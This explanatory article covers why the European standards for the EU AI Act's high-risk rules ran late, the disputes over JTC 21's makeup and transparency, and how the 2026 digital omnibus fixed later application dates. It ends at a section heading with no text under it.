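# Delays to the EU AI Act's harmonised standards and the digital omnibus response

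## How the AI Act relies on technical standards, and the original timetable

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act bans a few practices, leaves most AI systems unregulated, and places its heaviest obligations on high-risk AI systems. Companies may sell or use these systems in the EU only if the systems meet requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight.

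Those requirements are general. EU legislators left the technical detail to European standards, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. The standards were late, and the EU gave this as one of its reasons for postponing the high-risk rules in July 2026. It did so through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, also called the digital omnibus on AI.

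### High-risk systems and the duties of their providers

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. One is that its use is listed in Annex III; National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. A system in a listed area is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but one that profiles people is always high-risk.

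The other route is through Annex I, which lists existing EU product laws, such as those on medical devices. An AI system is high-risk by this route if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and if that law also requires an independent body to assess the product before sale.

The two groups differ in their experience with EU product law. A maker of medical devices has worked with its standards and outside assessors for years, while a firm that sells software for sorting job applications may never have dealt with either.

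Most of the duties fall on the provider, meaning the company or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Articles 9 to 15 cover the system, and Article 17 covers the provider's organisation. The table below summarises each article, following Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the amended Act. It also shows the matching item from the list of standards that the Commission requested in 2023.

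| Article | What the provider must have or ensure | Standards requested in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | A risk management process that runs through the system's whole life | Risk management |
| 10 | Relevant, representative data, checked for bias | Governance and quality of datasets |
| 11 | Technical documentation that demonstrates compliance | No item of its own |
| 12 | Automatic logs of events | Record-keeping through logging |
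| 13 | Instructions and transparency for deployers (the organisations that use the system) | Transparency and information for users |
| 14 | A design that lets people oversee, override and stop the system | Human oversight |
| 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Three items, one for each property |
| 17 | A quality management system with written policies and procedures | Quality management, including monitoring after sale |

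A tenth item in the request deals with conformity assessment, the procedure by which a provider demonstrates that its system meets the requirements.

These articles leave a great deal open. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure, and Article 10 requires data to be "sufficiently representative". Article 9 requires testing against metrics and thresholds that the provider has defined in advance, but it doesn't specify any. If the job-application software wrongly rejected 5% of qualified men and 8% of qualified women, its maker could read the whole Act and still not know whether that gap is acceptable, or how many test cases it needs to measure the gap properly. Standards are supposed to settle such questions, or at least set a method for settling them.

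### Essential requirements in law, detail in standards

The EU has legislated for products this way since the Council of the European Communities' *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985), which national governments adopted to remove technical barriers to trade. CEN's *The 'New Approach'* explains that legislators set only the essential requirements a product must meet. Standards organisations then work out the technical specifications. Engineers can revise a standard without amending the law, and legislators don't have to argue about test methods.

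The arrangement works best when the legal requirements are clear. The EU's standardisation regulation (European Union, 2012) says that legislators should define them precisely so that standards organisations do not misinterpret them. Despite this advice, the AI Act leaves a lot for those organisations to decide. For example, what counts as "appropriate" accuracy in a system that helps decide who gets a loan is partly a question of values, but the Act leaves much of it to a technical committee.

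A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. It gains legal force when the Commission publishes its reference in the Official Journal of the EU, a step known as citation. Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a system that conforms to a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat it as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. In its FAQ on AI standards, the Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof to the authority that doubts the system's conformity.

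The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that a standard covers. A standard that covers half of Article 10, for example, gives a presumption only for that half. Each cited standard will include an annex that matches its clauses to the Act's requirements. Even a finished standard gives no presumption until it is cited.

The first paragraph of Article 40 ties the presumption of conformity for high-risk systems to the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, which leaves out Article 17 on quality management. The European Commission nevertheless requested a standard on quality management. It also treated a presumption for Article 17 as possible in its reply to an inquiry opened in September 2025 by the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog for maladministration. The 2026 amendments mention a presumption for both groups of duties, but only in a passage about joint standards for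 AI and product law. The legal weight of a cited standard on quality management is therefore less certain than that of the other standards.

Harmonised standards are voluntary. Article 17 requires a provider that does not use them to set out in its quality management system how else it ensures compliance. The provider must also make its own case that its data are representative enough and its system's accuracy is appropriate, and a national authority may disagree years later.

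The European Commission examined whether an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, could serve for Article 17. The standard, published in 2023, helps organisations set up a management system for AI. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had ruled the standard unsuitable because its understanding of "risk" and its objective are different.

### Biometric systems: where a missing standard changes the legal position

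For most Annex III systems, the lack of a standard is a practical problem. Providers of recruitment or credit-scoring systems check their own compliance, which the Act calls internal control, and may do so whether or not they have used a standard.

Biometric systems follow a different rule. They include systems for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces), biometric categorisation (sorting people into categories by their biometric data) and emotion recognition. Under Article 43(1), a provider of such a system may choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical requirements that the Commission can adopt itself when suitable standards are missing. A provider that has applied neither, or only part of the harmonised standard, must go to a notified body, an independent assessor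 designated by national authorities, which examines its quality management system and technical documentation.

Now suppose that no standard and no common specification exists. Every provider of a biometric system then needs an outside assessor, however thorough its own work has been. The choice that Article 43 offers is still on the books, but nobody can take it. (Where police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority, which is the public body that polices the rules, acts as the notified body.)

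The 2026 amendments did not change this rule. In Article 43, they replaced only the third paragraph, which covers Annex I systems, and a recital of the amending law confirms that biometric systems are currently the only Annex III systems that can require a notified body.

The new third paragraph sets a similar condition for products. Some product laws let a manufacturer do without an outside assessor if it has applied harmonised standards for the product. If the product is or contains a high-risk AI system, the manufacturer keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements in Articles 8 to 15. The amended text adds that classification as high-risk does not by itself require outside assessment, but a manufacturer that has applied only product standards still cannot meet the condition.

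### From request to citation

A harmonised standard begins with a standardisation request, a decision in which the Commission lists the standards it wants and sets a delivery date. The organisations that receive the request can refuse it.

Once they accept, drafting starts in the working groups of JTC 21, CEN and CENELEC's joint technical committee on AI. National standards bodies nominate the experts, a process that *How we work* describes for CEN/TC 278, a sister committee on transport systems. Adam Leon Smith wrote in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* that JTC 21 had hundreds of experts from 35 countries and was the largest committee structure anyone in the standards community had seen. Commission officials attend as non-voting observers. They explain the Act and comment on drafts but do not write them.

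A draft goes to enquiry when the committee considers it ready. National standards bodies collect comments from the public in their countries, form a national position and vote to approve, disapprove or abstain. The committee then works through the comments and prepares a final draft. It seeks consensus, which CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. Consensus does not require unanimity, but a well-organised minority that keeps objecting can delay a text for a long time, and this becomes more likely as more interests are involved.

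The committee's chair and secretary decide when to send the final draft to the formal vote. National bodies then have two months to vote, according to Austrian Standards' *European Standards (EN standards)*, and their votes are weighted by population. CEN's *Voting policy* gives separate approval criteria for standards that the Commission has requested. CEN and CENELEC introduced these criteria after a change in EU law in 2022. Nobody may change the technical content between the formal vote and publication. After CEN and CENELEC publish the text, national bodies issue it as a national standard.

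An ordinary standard is finished at that point, but a harmonised standard must still be assessed by the European Commission. The Commission plans to do this in-house, through its AI Office, using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. Reviewers will check, among other things, whether the text is clear enough to rule out arbitrary choices, whether others can reproduce its tests, and whether its requirements concern the product rather than the competence or resources of the company behind it. If the standard passes, the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. A member state or the European Parliament can still object afterwards, and the Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

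The Commission formally assesses a standard only after the text is finished, so a serious defect found at that point means further revision and adds months. Its officials sit in on the drafting mainly for this reason.

### The original timetable

CEN and CENELEC founded JTC 21 in June 2021, the year the Commission proposed the AI Act. The Commission issued its standardisation request, C(2023)3215, on 22 May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC accepted it. The request contained the ten items listed above. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) later replaced it and kept the same list.

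JTC 21 grouped the work on the ten items into five foundational standards: a trustworthiness framework, risk management, quality management, cybersecurity and a framework for conformity assessment. More specialised standards, on subjects such as datasets and bias, were to supplement them, according to a JTC 21 presentation circulated as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). Some commentators have counted as many as 40 standards, a figure Smith calls incorrect.

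CEN and CENELEC were due to deliver the standards in April 2025 but missed that date. The high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 for Annex I systems (the digital omnibus later moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028). The European Commission showed slides in early 2024 that scheduled the standards' citation in the Official Journal before the rules applied, so that companies would have usable standards by then.

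The timetable allowed about 23 months, from the request to the end of April 2025, for drafting, enquiry, comments and the formal vote. For more than half of that time, the drafters were working from a proposed version of the Act. The EU published the final version on 12 July 2024, which left them about nine and a half months to work from it.

The timetable left 15 months between delivery of the standards and the Annex III date, and 27 months before the Annex I date. Within the 15 months, the Commission had to assess and cite every standard, with time for any corrections, and companies then had to study the standards, change their systems, run tests, write the documentation and complete the conformity assessment. If assessment and citation had taken six months, providers of Annex III systems would have had nine months for the rest, and providers of Annex I systems would have had 21.

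The Act's application dates were fixed and did not depend on whether any standard existed, so each month that JTC 21 ran late left providers one month less to prepare.

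## The missed deadlines of 2025 and the reasons given for them

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) records that CEN and CENELEC warned of "significant delays" in September 2024, seven months before their first deadline. When that deadline came in April 2025, they told Euronews the work would extend into 2026, as Kroet reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (2025).

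Kroet's article already gave August 2025 as the due date. The Commission made that date official only on 23 June, when it replaced the original request with a new one, C(2025)3871, and gave CEN and CENELEC until 31 August, ten weeks later. The two bodies had publicly said two months earlier that they would miss that date, and they missed this deadline too. According to *Standardised bias?*, an academic commentary, the Commission had released a draft of the new request in January 2025, so the deadline may already have been outdated when the Commission adopted the request.

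In September 2025, JTC 21's secretariat showed national governments slides, circulated by the Council of the EU, that mistakenly gave the new deadline as August 2026. The decision set it at 31 August 2025. The slides also projected delivery of the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, and in October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC settled on the fourth quarter. The standards would therefore have arrived two to five months after 2 August 2026, when the rules for Annex III systems were still due to apply, and would then have needed to be assessed and cited.

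### A large committee with few writers

In its slides, the secretariat attributed the delay partly to the need for consensus among many different interests. Adam Leon Smith, who chairs the AIQI Consortium and follows the committee closely, gave the same reason in a newsletter post and added that agreement on key topics had taken longer than even the participants expected. CEN and CENELEC have an interest in this explanation because it presents the delay as a result of something commendable.

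The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), published for a JTC 21 task group, reported on each draft in November 2025. More than two months after the second deadline, the group writing the risk management standard was still working through members' requests to reconsider parts of the text. It had finished with the definitions and the requirements for the risk management system, and had reached the clause on the process itself. The draft had not yet gone to enquiry.

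The committee also had too few people who could draft standards. The secretariat said that many of its experts were new to the work, and Smith mentioned the standards organisations' limited resources. In his slides, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, Davenport appealed for more input on dataset governance and wrote "help welcomed" next to the section on measures of bias. He convenes the working group responsible for both subjects.

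An anonymous officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks corporate lobbying, that about twenty people kept up with the work and at most five wrote the standards. This is one person's rough estimate from one country, but it would explain why the largest committee anyone could remember was also short of staff. Most new members add comments for the drafters to answer, and few of them draft.

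### Standards for fundamental rights

When the Commission set the August 2025 deadline, it justified the extra time by calling the subject "technically complex and novel". Its request covers ten topics and asks for objectively verifiable criteria and, where applicable, methods for testing against them. A standard normally records what competent engineers already do, but Smith objects that some of these areas have no established practice to record.

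Harmonised standards had previously dealt mainly with product safety. A toy standard can limit a chemical because people broadly agree on what counts as harm and laboratories can measure the dose. There is no agreed limit for recruitment software that wrongly rejects more women than men, and there are several competing measures of fairness. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) concedes that bringing fundamental rights into product law "might appear as a new challenge".

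*Standardised bias?* describes a dilemma that other commentators have raised. A standards committee can settle value questions itself, arguably without the legitimacy to do so, or it can seek agreement among parties whose interests conflict. The commentary adds that agreement may be impossible while methods for detecting and reducing bias remain unsettled.

The order in which the drafts progressed fits this explanation rather well. By November 2025, the draft on quality management, a subject companies have dealt with for decades, had unanimous support in its working group and had gone to enquiry. The cybersecurity draft was almost ready for enquiry. The standards on datasets and bias did not yet have working drafts, which the group hoped to have in December.

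Novelty cannot fully explain the delays, because European standards on familiar subjects also run late, and the AI timetable made no allowance for that. Smith lists delays in other areas of EU product law, including the revision of a cement standard that has been under way for over a decade. He also mentions the cybersecurity rules for radio equipment, where the standards came so late that nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an outside assessor. Providers of biometric AI systems face the same position if no standard arrives.

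### Drafts that did not fit the law

In February 2025, two months before the first deadline, the Commission reviewed every draft. About a dozen officials from its digital department and its Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, went through the texts using the checklist that they will apply to the finished standards. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission named three main problems:

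- **Granularity.** The technical requirements had the wrong level of detail. The Commission did not tell the Ombudsman whether they were too vague or too specific, but its checklist rejects texts that leave room for arbitrary choices, so vagueness is the likelier fault.
- **Interplay.** The standards did not fit together properly. A provider that tests for bias, for example, needs the standards on datasets, bias and risk management to agree on what to test and what to do with the result.
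- **Structure and scope.** The division of subjects between and within the standards needed work.

Fixing problems like these takes more than rewording a few clauses. Nine months later, JTC 21 had only recently approved new scopes for the two parts of its trustworthiness framework, one on logging, transparency and human oversight and the other on accuracy and robustness. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the review had helped the experts by clarifying what the Commission expected. If so, the experts had worked for 21 months without a clear enough idea of what was expected, and the Commission is partly responsible.

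Adopting international standards would have been quicker than writing new ones. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) found that more than a third of the standards in development in JTC 21's published work programme closely resembled texts from ISO and IEC, the global standards organisations. But the Commission ruled out ISO/IEC 42001, the obvious candidate for quality management.

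The disagreement over "risk" affects what companies have to consider. In its January 2025 response to Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission said that ISO uses the word to mean risk to the organisation, while the AI Act means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the ISO meaning, the maker of the recruitment software could accept the risk that its product sometimes rejects good candidates unfairly, after comparing the likely cost of complaints with the expected sales. Under the Act, it has to consider what happens to the candidates. An expert who sat on both the European and the international committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that the ISO definition would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights".

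JTC 21 then went through ISO/IEC 42001 line by line, keeping what matched the Act and departing from the ISO text elsewhere. In its new request, the Commission made explicit that a harmonised standard should not be based on an international one unless their definitions, objectives and requirements are compatible.

### Whether industry slowed the work

According to *Bias baked in*, the fight over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. An anonymous expert said that large American technology companies had pushed hard for the international standard. Some interviewees suspected these companies of causing delay on purpose, because they preferred to set standards at ISO, where they have more influence.

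This is the only direct claim that industry influence made the standards late, and the evidence for it is weak. The suspicion that the delay was deliberate rests on interviews. The claim that the dispute caused a year's delay is more credible, since the dispute certainly happened and the Commission had to rule on it. But the dispute affected the quality management standard, which was the first of the requested standards to go to enquiry, so it does not explain why the drafts on datasets and bias were so much further behind.

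Corporate Europe Observatory mainly objects to the content of the standards and questions the right of JTC 21's members to write them. It argues that large companies want light standards that describe good practice and impose few enforceable requirements. It bases this partly on a count of the committee's members. CEN and CENELEC publish no list, so the group searched LinkedIn and other public sources for people described as members, by themselves or by others, and found 143. The table adds the remainder to the group's figures.

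| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies make up 55% of the JTC 21 members that Corporate Europe Observatory identified. In its first response, in January 2025, the Commission acknowledged that industry was "the majority of participants", called this natural for technical work, and said that civil society took part in larger numbers than in other safety standards. The Commission's list of registered experts had more than 200 names, so the campaign group had found at most about 70% of them. The group saw no reason to think that some kinds of member advertise their role more than others. That seems doubtful, because consultants who sell advice on the AI Act have a good reason to mention JTC 21 on LinkedIn.

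By February 2026 the Commission was citing a different figure, from a questionnaire that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness had launched in March 2025. It told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It did not give the number of replies or a figure for each group, and only participants can access the platform that holds the results.

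The two counts may conflict less than they appear to. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with industry because nobody knows who their clients are, but a consultant might well tick "independent" on a questionnaire. In the campaign group's sample, 38% of people were employed by corporations, and the other 62% included the consultants. Much of the argument therefore depends on whom the consultants work for, which members don't have to disclose.

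Neither count measures influence very well. National standards bodies cast the votes, and a multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, although delegation leaders must present the position their national committee has agreed. European-level civil society organisations have no vote. However, an association of small businesses leads the working group that drafts the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the trade union confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness.

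Broader participation would probably not have produced the standards sooner. The secretariat listed the inclusion of different stakeholders among the things that take time.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025, and Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry that September. The complaint concerned the transparency and balance of the drafting of the standards, and whether the Commission had done enough to ensure both. It relied on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice.

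In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court held that the Commission must subject the standards organisations' work to "detailed monitoring" and check that final drafts comply before it publishes their references. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it held that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing them. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the process of making these standards must also be open. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, release minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests, following the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

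The Commission had already weakened its position in January 2025 by writing that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or for how CEN and CENELEC produced them. European Ombudsman Anjinho called this claim difficult to reconcile with the case law in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened the inquiry.

In its February 2026 reply, the Commission accepted responsibility for detailed monitoring and for checking the final texts, but left the technical content to CEN and CENELEC. It rejected most of the other points. It argued that *Public.Resource.Org* does not extend to drafts, minutes or agendas, because a standard has legal effect only once the Commission cites it, and that releasing these documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also argued that the ban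 on conflicts of interest in the rules on expert groups would exclude every company that makes AI systems, and that the committee needs those companies' expertise.

The last argument is a good reason not to copy the expert-group rules wholesale, but not a reason to keep affiliations secret. The argument about citation also has an awkward result, since the public may read the finished standard and still never learn who wrote it. In an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho pointed out that the Court had taken no position on access to minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting on what legal means the Commission could use to demand more openness.

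The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises her decision of 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards organisations to account, that its review of the finished standards was meaningful, and that it was working to increase civil society's participation. She nevertheless encouraged the Commission to use its means to make the organisations' procedures more transparent, and suggested ways to do so.

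The finding clears the Commission's supervision but does not settle whether industry has too much weight in JTC 21. The Commission does not have to follow the suggestions. The underlying law may also change. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) reports that the Commission has proposed a new standardisation regulation to replace the one from 2012.

### The acceleration package of October 2025

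CEN and CENELEC had meanwhile decided to change the procedure. On 30 September 2025 their technical boards stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request, which kept its experts on the late standards. At a meeting on 14–16 October they went much further. They set out the new measures in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*:

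- A small drafting group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive the texts for information and final comments.
- If national bodies approved a draft at enquiry, CEN and CENELEC would publish it without a formal vote.
- Comments received during such an enquiry would wait for the next edition, on which JTC 21 would start work immediately after publication.

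*European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts* (Bertuzzi, 2025) called the move unprecedented and reported strong opposition among the specialists. The next day, the people leading work on several of the standards asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus process. They argued that handing the drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a summary by the law firm CMS, adds that the fast-tracked drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, the subjects on which the experts had found it hardest to agree.

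CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary. They said that working groups would still see each draft and that the enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders. The chair of JTC 21 then drew up a plan for carrying out the package that took account of the experts' concerns.

The critics' objection about the comments has some merit, because the package kept the vote at enquiry but dropped the vote on the corrected text. A majority could therefore approve a draft with known faults, and CEN and CENELEC would publish it with those faults.

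Skipping the formal vote might not save time if a fault raised at enquiry made the text unfit for citation, because JTC 21 would have to correct it after publication. For drafts with only minor comments, however, it saves at least two months, plus the time needed to prepare a final text.

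## From calls to "stop the clock" to a law with fixed dates

Companies and some governments began calling on the EU to "stop the clock" months before CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the standards. They wanted the EU to suspend the AI Act's coming obligations until standards and guidance existed.

### Who asked for a pause, and who opposed it

Poland raised a possible pause at a meeting of EU ministers in early June 2025, and the Czech Republic asked for a delay of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. China Daily reported that large American technology companies had already lobbied against the Act and that the US government also wanted a delay.

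The best-known request was an open letter headed "Stop the Clock", published on 3 July 2025 by the EU AI Champions Initiative, a European business coalition led by the investment firm General Catalyst. The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) counted 46 executives backing it, including those of Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa and the French AI developer Mistral. The list on the coalition's website has since grown to 58 names, five of them from trade associations. More than 30 AI start-ups sent the EU a separate letter in the same week.

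The executives asked for a two-year pause on the high-risk rules and on the obligations for general-purpose AI models (the kind behind chatbots), which were due to start only a month later. They argued that companies needed time because standards and guidelines were still in preparation, and that the EU needed time for "further simplification of the new rules". Finished standards would meet the companies' need, but simplification requires the EU to rewrite parts of the Act.

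Campaigners answered that month with their own letter, 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). Academics, experts and organisations working on fundamental rights and consumer protection signed it to oppose any delay to the Act or reopening of its text. They were worried about growing pressure from national governments as well as pressure from companies.

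### How the Commission changed its position

In June 2025, the Commission said it was open to a pause if the tools for compliance weren't ready in time, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). It refused a general pause in July, though Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported this as a decision "at this stage". The obligations for general-purpose models took effect in August as planned.

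Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, treated the high-risk rules separately. Out-Law News reported that she told Politico the Commission would decide by the end of August whether to delay them, and that the decision would depend partly on whether the standards were finished. CEN and CENELEC missed their second deadline at the end of August.

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (COM(2025) 836) proposed a delay on 19 November 2025. The Commission had run several consultations that year, including a call for evidence in September and October that drew 513 responses. It concluded from these that missing standards and guidance, and the late appointment of national authorities, jeopardised the high-risk rules. It did not propose the two-year pause that the companies wanted, and it left the obligations for general-purpose models in force.

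### How the proposed mechanism would have worked

The Commission wanted to tie the start of the high-risk rules to its own decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. These measures could include harmonised standards, common specifications or the Commission's own guidelines. The rules would apply to Annex III systems 6 months after the decision and to Annex I systems 12 months after it.

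Each group also had a backstop date. The rules would apply to Annex III systems on 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to Annex I systems on 2 August 2028 at the latest, even if the Commission had not adopted a decision. The table shows some possible cases.

| Commission's decision | Rules start for Annex III systems | Rules start for Annex I systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 | 1 June 2027 | 1 December 2027 |
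| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| 1 July 2027 | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 1 July 2028 |
| 1 September 2027 | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 2 August 2028 (backstop) |
| None | 2 December 2027 (backstop) | 2 August 2028 (backstop) |

A decision after 2 June 2027 would have had no effect on Annex III systems, because the backstop date would have come first. For Annex I systems, the cut-off was 2 August 2027.

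This left the Commission little time to base a decision on finished standards. CEN and CENELEC planned to deliver the first ones in the fourth quarter of 2026, so the Commission would have had between five and eight months to assess them, cite them and adopt its decision before the Annex III cut-off. If it had waited for the complete set, the backstop date would probably have applied anyway. The mechanism would have mattered mainly if the Commission had accepted guidelines, or a partial set of standards, as adequate.

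### The case for the link and the case against it

The argument for the mechanism is that the EU should not impose a duty before companies have the means to meet it. Providers who prepare without standards may have to redo their work when the standards arrive, which small firms can least afford. The mechanism also allowed the rules to protect people sooner. With a decision on 1 March 2027, they would have applied to Annex III systems three months before the backstop date for those systems, and to Annex I systems five months before theirs.

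The Commission only partly followed this principle, since its backstop would have imposed the rules even without standards. The principle is also debatable, because providers can comply without harmonised standards, though with more work and less certainty.

One objection to the link is that nobody could have planned around it. If the Commission had adopted its decision as soon as the law took effect in late July 2026, the Annex III rules would have started in late January 2027. Without a decision, they would have started in December 2027. A company selling recruitment software would have had to budget for a start date anywhere in those ten months, with only six months' firm notice.

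The mechanism would also have given the Commission a lot of discretion. The proposal did not define "adequate" or say which measures had to be available. The Commission would have written the guidelines, assessed the standards and then judged whether the result was good enough to start the clock. A government or company that disliked the date could have pressed the Commission to decide earlier or later.

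Some of the companies that wanted later rules also employ members of JTC 21, and under the mechanism slow drafting could have postponed those companies' obligations, although the backstop limited how much they could gain. Fixed dates remove this incentive, but the omnibus has given companies a reason to hope that late standards will bring another postponement.

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment of the amendments. It called them "technical in nature" and said there were no policy options it could meaningfully test and compare. But a fixed date was an obvious alternative to a conditional one, and Parliament and the Council both chose it within four months.

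### Why Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates

The Council of the EU, where national governments vote on laws, acted first. In January 2026, its presidency circulated a compromise text that removed the Commission's power to trigger the rules, as MLex's *EU countries edge toward fixed AI Act legal deadlines* reported. The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March.

Five days later, two European Parliament committees voted for fixed dates by 101 to 9, with 8 abstentions. They considered the conditional approach too uncertain, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Act gets its first real haircut* (2026). The full Parliament adopted its position on 26 March.

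The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a negotiating document, sets out the Commission's proposal, Parliament's position, the Council's position and the draft agreement in four columns. Parliament and the Council had made almost the same change. Both dropped the decision and the 6- and 12-month periods, and made the Commission's backstop dates the only dates.

The Council and Parliament differed slightly on what the Commission should do in the meantime. The Council wrote in a recital (part of a law's introductory reasoning) that the timely availability of guidance, standards and common specifications was "important". Parliament went further, writing that the Commission "should ensure" that support was in place in due time. The final text contains both sentences. Parliament also excluded from the postponement Article 6(5), which requires the Commission to issue guidelines on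 what counts as high-risk.

Fixed dates were an easy choice for the negotiators. The dates were already in the proposal, so nobody had to bargain over new ones, and companies could plan for them. The original rules would also start to apply to Annex III systems on 2 August 2026 unless the amendment was in force by then, and a dispute about what "adequate" meant could have used up the remaining weeks. Parliament and the Council fixed the latest dates that the Commission's proposal allowed, which ruled out an earlier start.

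The talks between the three institutions, known as trilogues, still nearly ran out of time. The second round, which A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) listed for 28 April, ended without a compromise, according to Agence Europe's *AI omnibus* (2026). By then the institutions agreed on the dates, and the larger disagreement was over products. Parliament wanted to remove medical devices, toys, lifts and other products from the direct scope of the AI Act's high-risk requirements and regulate AI in them mainly through product law. The final agreement did this only for machinery.

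They reached that agreement on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), and the Council gave final approval on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July. The EU published it in the Official Journal on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original rules would have started to apply to Annex III systems.

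### What the law postponed

The European Union gives its reasons in recital 2 of the amending regulation, which attributes "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected" to the late preparation of standards and the late establishment of national governance and conformity assessment. Recital 40 also cites late common specifications and guidance. Finishing the standards on time might therefore not have been enough to keep the original dates.

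| Rules | Original start | Start under the amended Act |
|---|---|---|
| Bans in the original Act | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Obligations for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged for new systems; 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| High-risk rules, Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027, 16 months later |
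| High-risk rules, Annex I systems | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028, 12 months later |
| Ban on AI-generated sexual images of real people without their consent, and of children | None | 2 December 2026 |

Legislators added the last row's ban during the negotiations, so the omnibus tightened the Act as well as delaying parts of it.

The delay applies to Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, which cover classification, the requirements for systems, and the duties of providers and deployers. Section 5, which contains the articles on harmonised standards, common specifications and conformity assessment, is not delayed, so the Commission can cite standards or adopt common specifications now, well before providers have to comply with the requirements.

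### Systems already on the market

Article 111 decides what happens to a high-risk system that is on the market before the new dates. The Act applies to such a system only if its design changes significantly after the rules start. This exemption was in the original Act, but by moving the start of the rules, legislators also moved the cut-off for using it. (The amended article refers to a single date of application, while Article 113 now gives two. The natural reading is that each group of systems has its own cut-off.)

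The exemption covers a type and model of system, not just individual units. Under Recital 39, a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off may keep selling others of the same type and model afterwards, with no extra obligations or certification, as long as the design stays the same.

A company that first sells a recruitment system in November 2027 can keep selling it without ever meeting the high-risk requirements, provided it does not significantly change the design. A competitor that launches a similar system in January 2028 must comply from the first sale. Under the original dates, both would have had to comply.

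For systems launched between August 2026 and December 2027, the postponement may amount to a permanent exemption. The number of systems that benefit will depend on what authorities treat as a significant change. Software companies update their products often, and a provider that retrains its model every few months may lose the exemption quickly. But the rule gives providers a reason to launch before the cut-off and then avoid large changes, including some that would make a system safer.

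Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. The omnibus kept that date. It applies to a police force that starts using a high-risk system in 2027, whereas a private employer that buys an exempt recruitment system that year has no deadline.

### Criticism from both directions

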